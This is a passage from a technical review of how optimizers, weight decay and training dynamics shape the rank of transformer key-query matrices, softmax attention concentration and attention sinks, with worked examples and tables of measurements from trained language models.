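and the imbalance shrinks as exp(−2λt). Once D is zero, ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) equals the nuclear norm of M, and the penalty on the two matrices has become a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the two penalised losses also have matching local minima. The result holds for any differentiable loss, without assumptions about the data.

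Suppose the product has to fit a target matrix with singular values 1, 0.6 and 0.2 under squared error, and λ = 0.4. The penalty on two factors subtracts λ from each singular value and stops at zero, leaving 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which reduces the rank from 3 to 2. The same penalty on a single matrix divides each value by 1.4, leaving 0.71, 0.43 and 0.14, so the rank stays at 3.

Language models usually train with AdamW, which applies weight decay as a separate step after the Adam update. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, this form of decay has the same equilibrium points as a penalised loss. They tested the prediction by training models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, while varying the decay on the attention weights. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of the sum of all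 singular values, unsquared. The rank of the key-query matrix M fell as the decay increased, and the common setting of 0.1 reduced it noticeably compared with no decay.

Changing the weight decay on the attention weights hardly affected performance. With a decay of 0.1 on the feed-forward layers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.72 with no attention decay, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25. The standard errors are as large as 0.03, so these differences are weak evidence that any particular rank is best.

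Kobayashi and colleagues also examined the published weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Corresponding rows of W_Q and W_K had nearly equal lengths, and ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) was almost equal to the nuclear norm of M. These measurements suggest that weight decay had come to act as a nuclear-norm penalty, but they do not show how much the penalty lowered the rank.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a weaker effect at the usual weight decay of 0.1. In OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the key-query matrices stayed close to the maximum rank that the head width allows. A decay of 1.0 cut the rank roughly in half. The product of the value and output matrices kept nearly full rank even at 1.0, although the same algebra applies to it.

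One possible reason for the weak effect is that AdamW's decay acts slowly. At each step it multiplies a weight by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. With γ = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, decay alone takes about 10,000 steps to shrink a weight by a factor of e, compared with about 1,000 steps when λ = 1.

Raising the weight decay increases validation loss in some settings. For the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a decay of 0.6 gave the lowest validation loss among the values tested. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than both 0.3 and 1.0. Models pretrained with more decay did better after fine-tuning, and Han and colleagues suggest that lower-rank key-query matrices may contribute by not fitting noise in the pretraining data. They did not test this separately from the other effects of weight decay.

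### Growth in steps from small weights

Low rank can also be a temporary stage of training. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin et al., 2023) proves that the rank of attention weights increases in steps when the weights start very close to zero. The proof covers transformers with diagonal attention matrices, where gradient flow trains only the attention weights.

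Each diagonal entry of M is a product u_i·v_i, with u_i from one matrix and v_i from the other. While all the weights are tiny, the force g_i on this product hardly changes. If g_i is positive, the sum u_i + v_i grows as exp(g_i t). An entry that starts at scale α therefore becomes large after a time of about log(1/α)/g_i, and the entry with the strongest force does so first.

For example, suppose α is 0.001 and two entries have forces 2 and 1. The first entry becomes large at about t = 3.5, when the weights behind the second are still near 0.03. The loss then drops quickly, and the forces on the remaining entries change. The loss plateaus again until another entry becomes large. In each stage, the rank of one head's key-query product or value-output product increases by at most one. Zhao and Thrampoulidis derived a similar order for next-token logits, in which strong singular directions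 appear before weak ones.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained image transformers without these restrictions. The difference between each key-query matrix's trained and initial values had low rank, and this rank grew gradually during training. It grew further on ImageNet, a large image collection, than on the smaller CIFAR-10.

A low-rank change does not make M itself low-rank. Ordinary random initialisation gives M the full rank d_h, and adding a rank-5 matrix to a random rank-64 matrix leaves a rank of at least 59. The effective rank falls much further only if the change becomes large compared with the initial matrix. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that earlier researchers did not find low-rank weights in transformers trained from the default initialisation, which is consistent with their own result.

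### How text statistics shape the first steps

These arguments describe which ranks training favours, but the data determine which patterns M contains. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the weights during the first steps of gradient descent. The model has several attention layers, a causal mask and residual connections, and is trained on next-token prediction on natural text. Each layer has a combined key-query matrix with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary.

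Starting from weights near zero, s steps of size η produce approximately

output weights ≈ sη·B

key-query weights ≈ (s⁴η⁴/8)·Q

once s is large enough to ignore lower powers of s. The matrix B records how often each word directly follows another. Its entry for words i and j is P(i)P(j|i) − P(i)/V, where P(i) is the frequency of word i, P(j|i) is the frequency of j after i, and V is the vocabulary size. The matrix Q combines B with a second table, which records how often one word appears anywhere earlier in the text before another.

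After s steps, the key-query weights have grown in proportion to s⁴, because attention cannot reduce the loss until the later weights are useful. The output weights grow in proportion to s and the value weights in proportion to s². The gradient on the key-query weights depends on the product of the two, so it grows as s³, and its sum over s steps grows as s⁴. At this stage, all layers have nearly the same key-query pattern.

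The rank of the early key-query matrix is therefore the rank of a fixed table of text statistics. The theorem does not imply that this table has low rank, and combining the key and query matrices into one removes the rank limit of d_h and the preference for a small nuclear norm. If common words dominate the counts, we might expect the table to have a few large singular values, but this depends on the text and has to be measured.

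The theorem also covers only a very short early stage of training. For texts of 1,024 tokens, it allows at most about 0.02/η steps, where η is the step size, or 20 steps when η is 0.001. In experiments, Im and colleagues found that the learned weights closely matched the formulas and continued to match them beyond this stage.

*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) calculates the spectrum at the end of training and relates the singular values to the training and test error. It does this in the limit of very large dimensions, for a simplified head with tied key and query weights, which ordinary language models do not use. If W_Q and W_K are the same matrix, its squared Frobenius norm equals the nuclear norm of M, so weight decay would favour low rank without first having to balance two matrices.

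### Does the argument hold for Adam?

Adam divides the recent average gradient of each weight by an estimate of that gradient's typical size plus a small constant ε. Near the limit that the max-margin theorems describe, the gradients almost vanish, so ε dominates the denominator and Adam behaves much like gradient descent. This explains why Wu and colleagues, who keep ε fixed, get the same Frobenius solution as with gradient descent. By the same reasoning, training separate key and query matrices should lead to the nuclear-norm solution, but their theorem covers only a combined key-query matrix.

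In ordinary training, gradients are usually much larger than ε, so Gronich and Vardi (2026) leave ε out of their analysis in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They prove that without ε, Adam favours weights whose largest absolute entry is as small as possible for a given margin. Their theorem covers two-class problems, assumes that the direction of the weights converges, and guarantees only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. It does not apply to softmax attention, because it requires a homogeneous model, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant.

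In the example with the unseen pair, if d_h = 2 and each token vector lies along its own axis, minimizing this norm would give a largest entry of 0.71. Reaching this value makes all the query and key vectors equal, so the fourth score is 1 and M has rank one, as under the nuclear norm. If we rotate the token vectors by 45 degrees, four equal scores need a largest entry of at least 1, while a rank-two solution with a fourth score of 0 needs only 0.87. The nuclear norm is the same in both coordinate systems, but Adam's preference for low rank in the first case depends on the coordinates.

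AdamW raises a similar problem for the weight decay argument. Kobayashi and colleagues analyse a penalty on squared size, but Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 proof by Xie and Li that the limit points of AdamW satisfy the conditions for minimising the loss under a bound on the largest weight. In Kobayashi and colleagues' AdamW experiments, the imbalance between the factors still vanished and the rank fell. The evidence that weight decay lowers the rank of M under AdamW is therefore mainly experimental.

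### Muon favours equal singular values

Muon's updates have equal singular values, so weak patterns grow as fast as strong ones. This removes the advantage that strong patterns have when gradient descent trains separate key and query matrices. The spectral-norm result of Wu and colleagues covers only a combined key-query matrix. For separately trained matrices in homogeneous models, Gronich and Vardi find that Muon favours solutions in which the larger of the two spectral norms is small.

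Splitting M into two factors does not change the preferred solution in this case. If σ_1 is the largest singular value of M, an even split gives each factor a spectral norm of √σ_1, and no split can bring the larger of the two norms below that. Minimising the larger norm is therefore equivalent to minimising the spectral norm of M, whereas minimising the Frobenius norms of the factors is equivalent to minimising the nuclear norm of M.

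The following table applies each norm to query 2 and token b, the pair missing from training. The proofs don't cover some of its entries, because Wu and colleagues require orthonormal token vectors and Gronich and Vardi exclude softmax attention.

| Optimizer | Trained weights | What it minimises | Score of the unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | M | Frobenius norm of M | 0 |
| Gradient descent | W_Q and W_K | nuclear norm of M | 1 |
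| Adam with ε | M | Frobenius norm of M | 0 |
| Adam without ε | W_Q and W_K | largest entry of either matrix | 1 before rotation, 0 or less after |
| Muon | M | spectral norm of M | −1 |
| Muon | W_Q and W_K | larger spectral norm of the two | −1 |

With a score of −1, the two rows of M are orthogonal and both singular values are √2, so the matrix has full rank and a flat spectrum. At five times this size, the layer would put only 0.7% of its attention on b, although no training text trained it to avoid b.

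*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports a related failure in a linear network without attention. The network connected seven input sources to seven output destinations through one shared layer and was trained on 14 of the 49 pairings. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a simplified Muon without momentum both fitted these pairings perfectly. Under SGD, the shared layer had a rank of about 4, which matched the task, and the network answered correctly on the unseen pairings. Under the simplified Muon, the layer had a much higher effective rank and the network failed on the unseen pairings.

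Dragutinović and colleagues found the same contrast in a two-layer transformer with softmax attention. The model learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and was then tested on steps of −2. When trained with SGD, it handled the new step almost as well as the familiar step of 2, and its heads were effectively low-rank. When trained with Muon, it did poorly on the new step and used both heads more equally. They also analysed linear attention, which omits the softmax, with rank-one heads. The model learned the heads one at a time under gradient flow and all together under the simplified Muon.

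These comparisons use SGD, which is rarely used to train large language models. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on small language models. The stable rank of the weights collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon, and Muon also reached a lower validation loss. On a small image transformer, the rank did not collapse under AdamW, and AdamW gave the better result. Separate experiments tested the nuclear-norm argument directly by recovering a matrix from a limited set of measurements. Muon's solutions did not match those with the smallest nuclear norm.

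*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that the singular values of the query and key weights are more even under Muon than under Adam. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that the query and key matrices each have a higher stable rank under Muon.

The singular values of M depend on how the singular directions of W_Q and W_K align inside the head, as well as on the singular values of the two matrices. For example, when both matrices have singular values 2 and 1 and their stronger directions align, M has singular values 4 and 1 and an effective rank of 1 at 90%. If the stronger direction of each aligns with the weaker direction of the other, both singular values of M are 2 and its effective rank is 2.

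## Why softmax attention concentrates on few tokens

Low-rank attention logits can concentrate attention on a single token if they are large enough, as in the example of eight tokens on a circle. Several theorems explain why training widens the gaps between attention logits until a few tokens hold most of the weight. Some cover tasks that can only be solved by concentrating attention, while others show that softmax and gradient descent concentrate it even when spreading it evenly would also work.

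### Training logits and value vectors together

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study the last step of an attention head in isolation. One query sees p tokens, and token i has an attention logit a_i and a value vector v_i. The output is

o = s_1 v_1 + … + s_p v_p,  where s = softmax(a)

In a transformer, one matrix produces the value vectors of all tokens, and queries and keys determine the logits. Here, each logit and each value vector is instead a free variable, so training can make any token supply any output.

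The model solves a two-class problem with a fixed target direction b of length 1. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−b·o)), which falls as the output moves further along b. Let u_i = b·v_i be the value score of token i, and let m = b·o be the average value score, weighted by attention. Under gradient flow,

du_i/dt = γ s_i

da_i/dt = γ s_i (u_i − m)

γ = 1/(1 + exp(m))

The factor γ measures the remaining error and shrinks as m grows. A token's logit rises only if its value score is above the weighted average, and its value score grows at a rate proportional to its attention weight. A token with a slightly higher value score therefore gains attention, which makes its value score grow faster. Varre and colleagues compare this to the replicator equation in evolutionary biology, in which types with above-average fitness spread.

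If attention starts uniform and the value scores start unequal, the order of the tokens provably never changes. When token i starts ahead of token j, the difference exp(−a_j) − exp(−a_i) grows at a rate proportional to u_i − u_j, because m cancels. The difference u_i − u_j grows at a rate proportional to s_i − s_j. Each difference makes the other grow, so neither can shrink to zero.

The loss approaches zero and the attention weight on one token approaches 1. It is the token whose randomly initialized value vector had the largest component along b, so the task does not influence which token it is.

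The matrix of value vectors also approaches rank one, because only the leading token's value score grows without limit. A linear network without softmax approaches rank one too, but its dominant pattern can combine many tokens, whereas softmax reduces the pattern to a single token.

### How slowly the leading token takes over

Varre and colleagues prove that the weights on all the other tokens shrink at least as fast as a constant divided by (log t)². For two tokens whose value scores start at 1 and −1, the equations have an exact solution, in which the leading weight at time t = exp(m) + m − 1 is ½(1 + m/√(m² + 4)).

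| Training time t | Gap between the attention logits | Weight on the leading token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 86.8% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 98.0% | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 99.5% | 0.000001 |

This task does not require concentrated attention. If both weights stayed at 50%, the loss would still approach zero, but it would take exactly twice as long to reach any given value.

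Late in training, the gap between the logits grows like 2 log(log t), so squaring the training time adds only about 1.4. In the max-margin theorem for a single attention layer, the value vectors are fixed and the growing part of the logits increases like log t. Here the value vectors aren't fixed, and most of the growth is in the leading value vector rather than the logits.

### Squared error and other attention functions

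Under squared error, the output has to match a target vector instead of moving further and further in one direction. The equations keep the same form, but the error γ now shrinks exponentially, so its total over training is finite and attention concentrates only partly. For example, if two tokens start with attention weights of 60% and 40%, their value vectors start at zero and the target has length 1, the weights end at about 64% and 36%.

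Slower convergence leaves more time for attention to concentrate. Varre and colleagues confirmed this by making the regression problem increasingly ill-conditioned, which slowed training and produced sparser attention. When they trained the model to match a target probability distribution, attention concentrated less than in classification. We might therefore expect weaker concentration in next-token prediction when a context has several possible continuations, because the best logits for those continuations differ by finite amounts.

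Concentration also depends on the attention function. If a sigmoid applied to each token separately replaces the softmax, the average m disappears from the equation for a_i. A token's logit then rises whenever its own value score is positive, regardless of the other tokens, and the simulations showed no comparable concentration. Dividing by a sum restores the link between tokens, but that may not be enough to concentrate attention. Weights proportional to a_i² could become one-hot (all the weight on one token), while weights proportional to a_i typically did not.

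Concentrated attention can make a classifier rely too heavily on a single token. Varre and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of ten tokens, any one of which was enough to identify the label. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, replacing only the most attended token with one from another class easily reversed the prediction. The effect weakened with more heads and layers, since different heads concentrated on different tokens.

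### Attention that freezes before one token takes over

An earlier theorem, from *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), describes how attention becomes sparse and then almost stops changing in a one-layer model trained on next-token prediction. Training directly updates one table of attention logits between pairs of vocabulary words and another table that converts the attended words into next-token logits. The analysis assumes that the model has no positional information, that texts are very long and that the output table learns much faster than the attention table.

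Tian and colleagues distinguish distinct words, which appear before only one of the possible next words, from common words such as "the", which appear before several. When attention starts out uniform, the logits of distinct words rise. If there is only one common word, its logit falls. If there are several, this result needs further conditions.

Among the distinct words for one next word, the most frequent gains on the rest. Let ρ be the ratio of its total attention weight to that of another distinct word. If its logit has risen by z since the start of training,

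ρ(t)² − 1 = (ρ(0)² − 1)·exp(2z)

If one word is twice as frequent as another, ρ starts at 2 and rises to 4 by the time exp(2z) reaches 5. Rare distinct words therefore lose their share first.

The change slows sharply after about 2K log(M)/η steps, where K is the number of possible next words, M is the vocabulary size and η is the learning rate of the output table. This is roughly 280 steps when K = 10, M = 1,000 and η = 0.5. Before this point, exp(2z) can grow as a power of the number of steps, but afterwards it grows only logarithmically. Tian and colleagues derive the transition for a single common word, using several approximations.

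In a test of the theory on a synthetic task with two possible next words and a vocabulary of 30, attention concentrated on the most frequent distinct words. Raising the learning rate of the output table from 1 to 10 made training converge faster but left attention less sparse. In one-layer and three-layer transformers trained on WikiText, first-layer attention also became sparse and then froze, even though the learning rate stayed constant.

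### Why the two end states differ

The main difference is how fast the output side learns. If the logits in the earlier two-token example learn 100 times more slowly than the value vectors, the leading token has only about 58% of the attention after a million units of time, compared with 99.5% at equal rates. The loss is close to zero in both cases, so there is little error left to move the logits. Vashisht and Ramaswamy's simulations, in which attention stayed close to uniform when the key-query side learned slowly, fit the same explanation.

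The two models also assume different data. In the model of Tian and colleagues, the pressure on attention to concentrate comes from words that appear in the contexts of several next words. As these common words lose attention, the contexts become easier to tell apart and the pressure falls. In the value-softmax model, concentration itself reduces the loss slightly faster, so the pressure lasts as long as any error remains.

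The theorems are compatible because the leading word in Tian and colleagues' model never stops gaining attention, though it gains very slowly. Tian and colleagues describe a stage that would look final in any real training run, whereas Varre and colleagues describe the limit of infinite training time.

### Tasks that need concentrated attention

Concentration is much less surprising when the answer is at one position in the context. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) designed such a task in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*. The context is a series of random Gaussian vectors, and the query is correlated with one of them. The model has to find that vector and output the one that follows it. The vectors are new in every example, so memorising pairs does not help.

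Transformers learned this with two heads in successive layers. A previous-token head marks each vector with the one before it, and an induction head uses these marks to find the match and copy the vector that follows it. Both heads appeared just as the loss dropped sharply. Four kinds of model without attention, with about the same number of parameters (2.5 to 3 million), still had a much higher loss even after 30 times as many training steps.

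In their theorem, Gonon and colleagues fix the previous-token head and the value matrix and train only a combined key-query matrix. If the squared error falls to zero and several technical conditions hold, this matrix grows in the max-margin direction for the Frobenius norm. The smallest gap between the attention logits of the match and a distractor then grows like ½ log t, where t is the number of training steps. After a million steps, the gap is about 6.9, so the closest distractor gets about a thousandth of the match's attention weight.

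In this setting, attention becomes one-hot even under squared error, because the value vectors are fixed and cannot be adjusted to fit the target. With high probability over the random data, no finite key-query matrix achieves zero error. In an example run, the trained matrix aligned closely with the predicted direction. In other configurations, the cosine similarity generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95, and it is unclear whether longer training would have brought it to 1.

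Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) show in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* that the result holds without freezing the value matrix. They trained a one-layer transformer with three heads on a task where the next token depends on the 12 previous positions, divided into three groups of four with decreasing influence.

| Training step | What the three heads attend to |
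|---|---|
| 0 | all positions evenly |
| 60 | all three mainly the most important group |
| 300 | two the most important group, one the second |
| 1,000 | each a different group |

Yüksel and colleagues analyse a regression version in which each group is a single position. They prove that if the heads start out identical, all of them converge to one-hot attention on the most important position. As in Varre and colleagues' regression case, the value matrices train at the same time under squared error, but here each head applies one value matrix to every position. Because the tokens are random and independent, no other attention pattern can reproduce the most important position's contribution. The even spread in Varre and colleagues' model therefore depends on its free value vectors.

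The number of patterns depends on the data. With only 600 training samples, the transformer concentrated on the first two groups and gave the third very little weight.

### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. This pattern, called an attention sink, is the clearest reason not to treat a large attention weight as a sign of relevant content. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) cites earlier work that found sinks even in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token rose sharply around layer 2, as did the length of that token's vector.

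Varre and colleagues show how optimisation alone could produce an attention sink. When every position has to output the same vector, as it might when a head adds a constant bias, their theorem predicts that training leads all positions to attend to the same single token, even though an even average over many tokens could also produce that vector.

One experiment compared attention functions in two-layer transformers on 13-token sequences. Each sequence contained ten random tokens followed by a cue for one of them, and the model had to predict the token that came after the cued one. A second-layer head counted as a sink head if it gave the first token more than 90% of its attention at the random positions. Attention functions with positive, normalised weights, including softmax, consistently produced more sink heads than versions without normalisation.

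The same experiments also show that softmax alone is not enough to produce sinks. When the loss counted only the final prediction, almost no sinks formed with any attention function. Sinks appeared when the model also had to keep its predictions uniform at the random positions, where a head with nothing to retrieve must avoid disturbing the output. This supports the main rival account, in which a sink lets a head do nothing.

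*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require attention to concentrate on one token. In the task it studies, the model must output the average of the earlier content tokens at a trigger token and zero at every other position. Softmax weights must sum to one even when the output should be zero, so the weight has to go to a token whose value vector is close to zero. The content tokens' value vectors cannot be close to zero, because the model needs them to compute the average at the trigger. So in a one-layer model with a small enough error, nearly all the attention at non-trigger positions goes to the first token, which has no content.

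For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without sinks by replacing softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. Trained models behaved the same way. Some heads in large models do something similar to this task. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

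If a head's output is close to zero, its sink should have a small value vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on that vector's length. If the sink receives at least 95% of the attention, no value vector is longer than 1, and the output is no longer than 0.01, then the sink's value vector can be at most 0.063 long.

One study found attention sinks with small value vectors in trained vision transformers, along with other sinks that had ordinary value vectors and broadcast the same information to many tokens. Setting the small value vectors to zero hardly changed the final representations, but replacing them with ordinary ones changed the representations noticeably. This is causal evidence that attending to these sinks lets a head do nothing, though it comes from image models. In the study's small synthetic version of the task, the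 key-query matrix had one dominant singular value. A head's low effective rank can therefore come from a mechanism that turns the head on or off instead of from matching content.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, propose that attention to a sink also helps the whole network by limiting how much information each attention layer mixes between tokens. Too much mixing can make the tokens' representations alike.

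These accounts are compatible with the optimisation argument because a head may need a way to do nothing, and softmax training may then settle on a single token for that purpose. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, says the do-nothing account explains both sinks and their small value vectors, but that the account does not yet describe how sinks develop during training.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tests which design choices affect sinks by training 7-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are across heads.

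| Model | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 32 heads of dimension 128, 100 billion tokens | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 200 billion tokens | 63.3% | 9.5 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 heads of dimension 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 |
| 512 heads of dimension 8 | 11.0% | 10.7 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the effect of head dimension to the extra room a wider head has to separate the sink's key from the other keys. Removing weight decay, which lets weights grow more freely, made sinks less common. Adding a gate that lets each head scale down its output depending on the current token nearly eliminated sinks, with little effect on perplexity. Language models therefore do not need sinks if they can switch a head off another way.

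### Limits on the size of attention logits

Exactly one-hot attention requires infinite gaps between logits, which some model designs prevent. Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key to length √d_h before taking their dot product. The attention logit is then √d_h times the cosine of the angle between them, so with d_h = 128 it cannot exceed 11.3.

Attention can still be highly concentrated under this limit. If one key points in the same direction as the query and all the others are perpendicular to it, the matching token gets up to 98.8% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 45% in a text of 100,000. The gap between logits can be larger if the other keys point away from the query. Many normalisation layers also include a learned scale, which training can increase to raise the limit.

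Sun and colleagues tested a design that combines normalised block outputs with query-key normalisation, which they take from the Olmo team's 2025 model report. The largest activations fell from 3,818 in the baseline to 92, but the sink ratio fell only from 46.0% to 42.0%, so sinks do not depend on extreme activations.

A fixed limit means that no part of the attention logits can grow forever, so the split into a growing part and a finite part can describe only a trend before the limit takes effect. The practical predictions change less, because the gaps in the examples above were 5.3 and 6.9 after a million units of training, and both are possible under normalisation with d_h = 128.

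Normalising queries and keys has a larger effect on the arguments about rank. Multiplying W_Q by 10 no longer changes any attention logit, so the size of the key-query matrix M does not indicate how large the logits are. The logits also depend on the length of each query and key before rescaling, and M alone does not determine those lengths. Kobayashi and colleagues' proof about weight decay does not cover these models, because the loss no longer depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product. The logit table still has rank at most d_h, because normalisation only rescales its rows and columns.

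Another method, clipping, scales down the query and key weights when logits become too large. Suppose the largest logit in a head reaches 400 and the permitted maximum is 100. Multiplying both W_Q and W_K by √(100/400) = ½ brings it back to 100 on the same text. A limit this high hardly restricts concentration, since a gap of 10 between two logits is enough to make the lower token's weight less than 1/20,000 of the higher one's. Clipping also multiplies every singular value of M by the same factor, so it doesn't change M's effective rank at that step.

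## What measurements of trained models show

In trained language models, a few components account for most of the variation in the attention logits, even though the strength of the key-query matrices that produce them is spread over many components. Lee measured both in five models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The inputs were 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith. For every head, Lee computed the full matrix of logits, including the entries that the causal mask hides, subtracted each row's mean and calculated the singular values. The table gives medians across heads.

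| Model | d_h | First component's share of the squared logits | Effective rank of the logits at 90% | Effective rank of M at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 72% | 2 | 49 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 43% | 8 | 38 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 42% | 11 | 75 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 41% | 11 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 46% | 10 | 66 |

The effective rank of the logits hardly changed from one text to another. It also depended little on the head size, d_h. Between the two LLaMA models, d_h doubles and the effective rank of M nearly doubles, but the effective rank of the logits rises only from 8 to 11.

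Lee concludes that the low rank lies in the data as the model represents it, and describes the weights as spectrally uniform, which overstates how flat their spectrum is. If W_Q and W_K were independent random matrices of the same shapes, M would need roughly 50 components in GPT-2, 54 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 105 in the three larger models. GPT-2 is close to this level, but the other four models are well below it. Zhang (2026), in *SAKI-RoPE*, reports a similar spectrum for the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B and calls it heavy-tailed. The stable rank was 27.7 out of 128, but reaching 99% of the squared size took 106 components.

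A strong bias towards a small nuclear norm would have left M with an effective rank far below d_h, which is not the case in any of the five models. A weak bias would be consistent with the results for the four newer models, but so would other effects of training.

### How flat weights can produce low-rank logits

The singular values of M describe how a head would respond if its inputs were spread equally across all directions. Real token vectors are concentrated in some directions more than others, and a direction contributes to the logits only if both the queries and the keys vary along it.

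This makes the logits much more concentrated than the queries or keys. If d_h is 128 and the variance along direction k is proportional to 1/k for both queries and keys, each needs 75 directions to reach 90% of its variance. The squared singular values of the logits are proportional to the product of the two variances, 1/k², so the logits need only 6 directions to reach 90%.

Measurements of queries and keys are consistent with low-rank attention logits. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) pooled the queries and keys of Qwen3-0.6B over a sample of text and found that each needed about 50 to 60 of 128 components to reach 90%. *Loki* (2024) had found, across 11 models and three datasets, that keys occupy fewer dimensions than the head provides.

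Some reported figures are much lower, but they depend on how rank is defined. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the queries and keys of LLaMA 70B have a stable rank of about 0.1% of the maximum. Stable rank is never below 1, so the maximum must be about 1,000 or more, and the figure cannot describe single heads of 128 dimensions. One strong direction shared by all tokens is enough to produce a low stable rank.

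The query and key weights determine which directions of the token vectors reach the queries and keys. *ShadowKV* (2024) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the keys before position encoding had lower rank than either the key weights or the token vectors those weights act on. The low rank of these keys therefore comes from how the weights and token vectors align.

### What ten components leave out

Components can explain most of the variance in the logits and still reproduce the attention weights poorly, because an error of 0.5 in one logit changes that token's weight relative to another's by a factor of 1.65. Lee rebuilt the attention weights from the leading components alone and summed the absolute errors in each row. This sum is at most 2, and half of it (the total variation distance) is the share of attention that goes to the wrong tokens.

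| Components kept | Mean error | Attention on the wrong tokens | Error in the worst row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31–0.46 | 16–23% | 0.90–1.31 |
| 20 | 0.18–0.29 | 9–15% | 0.52–0.84 |
| 40 | 0.05–0.14 | 3–7% | 0.16–0.39 |

With ten components, then, about a fifth of the attention goes to the wrong tokens, and in the worst rows around half does. Lee also proves an upper bound on the error. The bound shrinks as the singular vectors spread over more tokens, but it is too loose to help here. For 256 tokens, logits with a standard deviation of 1, and 2% of the variance left over after 20 components, the bound is above 5, although the error can never exceed 2.

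Finding the most attended tokens also takes more than ten directions. Zhang tested this on all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B with a text of 4,096 tokens. Each method compressed every key to a few numbers and estimated the logits from them. Zhang then counted how many of the 64 most attended tokens were also in the estimated top 64.

| Numbers kept per key | Directions from the weights alone | Directions from the keys | Directions from queries and keys |
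|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 27% | 68% | 73% |
| 32 | 37% | 75% | 80% |
| 64 | 56% | 83% | 88% |

The last method minimises the expected squared error in the logits, so it weights each direction by the spread of both queries and keys. A version that also accounts for position encoding reached 86% with 32 numbers. Using the model's weights alone gave weak results, which supports Lee's conclusion on a text 16 times as long. But even the best method missed about a quarter of the top tokens with 16 numbers, although 16 is higher than the effective rank Lee found for any of the five models.

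Sui and colleagues approximated the attention weights instead of the logits, and required an error of at most 0.25 in every row, on the same scale as Lee's. In 128-by-128 blocks from GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, their approximations typically needed 5 or 6 components. In BERT and two vision models, they needed about 18 to 22. These are upper limits, and the true minimum could be about a third as large. The comparison also favours GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, because for these models Sui and colleagues left out heads that attend mostly to nearby tokens and used only blocks in which later tokens attend to a shared opening passage. These blocks therefore contain no attention from a token to itself.

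### Offsets, baselines and the causal mask

Part of the low-rank structure may come from scores that tokens receive regardless of the query. If every query gives token j the same extra score b_j, these scores form a matrix with identical rows, which has rank one, and subtracting row means does not remove it. An attention sink produces such an offset. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) shows an example in a head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, where the logits for the first token are on average 6.1 above the row mean and other tokens have weaker vertical stripes.

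Lee did not report how much of the first component is an offset of this kind. Subtracting the column means as well would remove the offset. If the first component consisted entirely of this offset, the medians imply that the remaining logits would need about 7 components in GPT-2 instead of 2, and about 15 in the three largest models instead of 10 or 11. The logits would still have low rank, but GPT-2 would no longer look exceptional.

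Comparison with an untrained model would show how much of the effect comes from training. A table of logits between 256 independent random queries and keys needs about 44 components when d_h is 64 and about 70 when it is 128, far more than the measured values. But the token vectors of an untrained transformer are not independent, because they repeat whenever a word repeats, and position vectors or a shared average can add common directions.

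Lee does not report the rank of the logits in untrained models, and a literature search found no such values elsewhere. These values matter because a property found in trained models may already exist before training, as Lee's one comparison with untrained models shows. In 16 trained models, the largest squared key length in a head was on average about 1.5 times the mean, a regularity that Lee treats as the central finding of *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*. Randomly initialised models gave about the same value, so training preserves this property without creating it.

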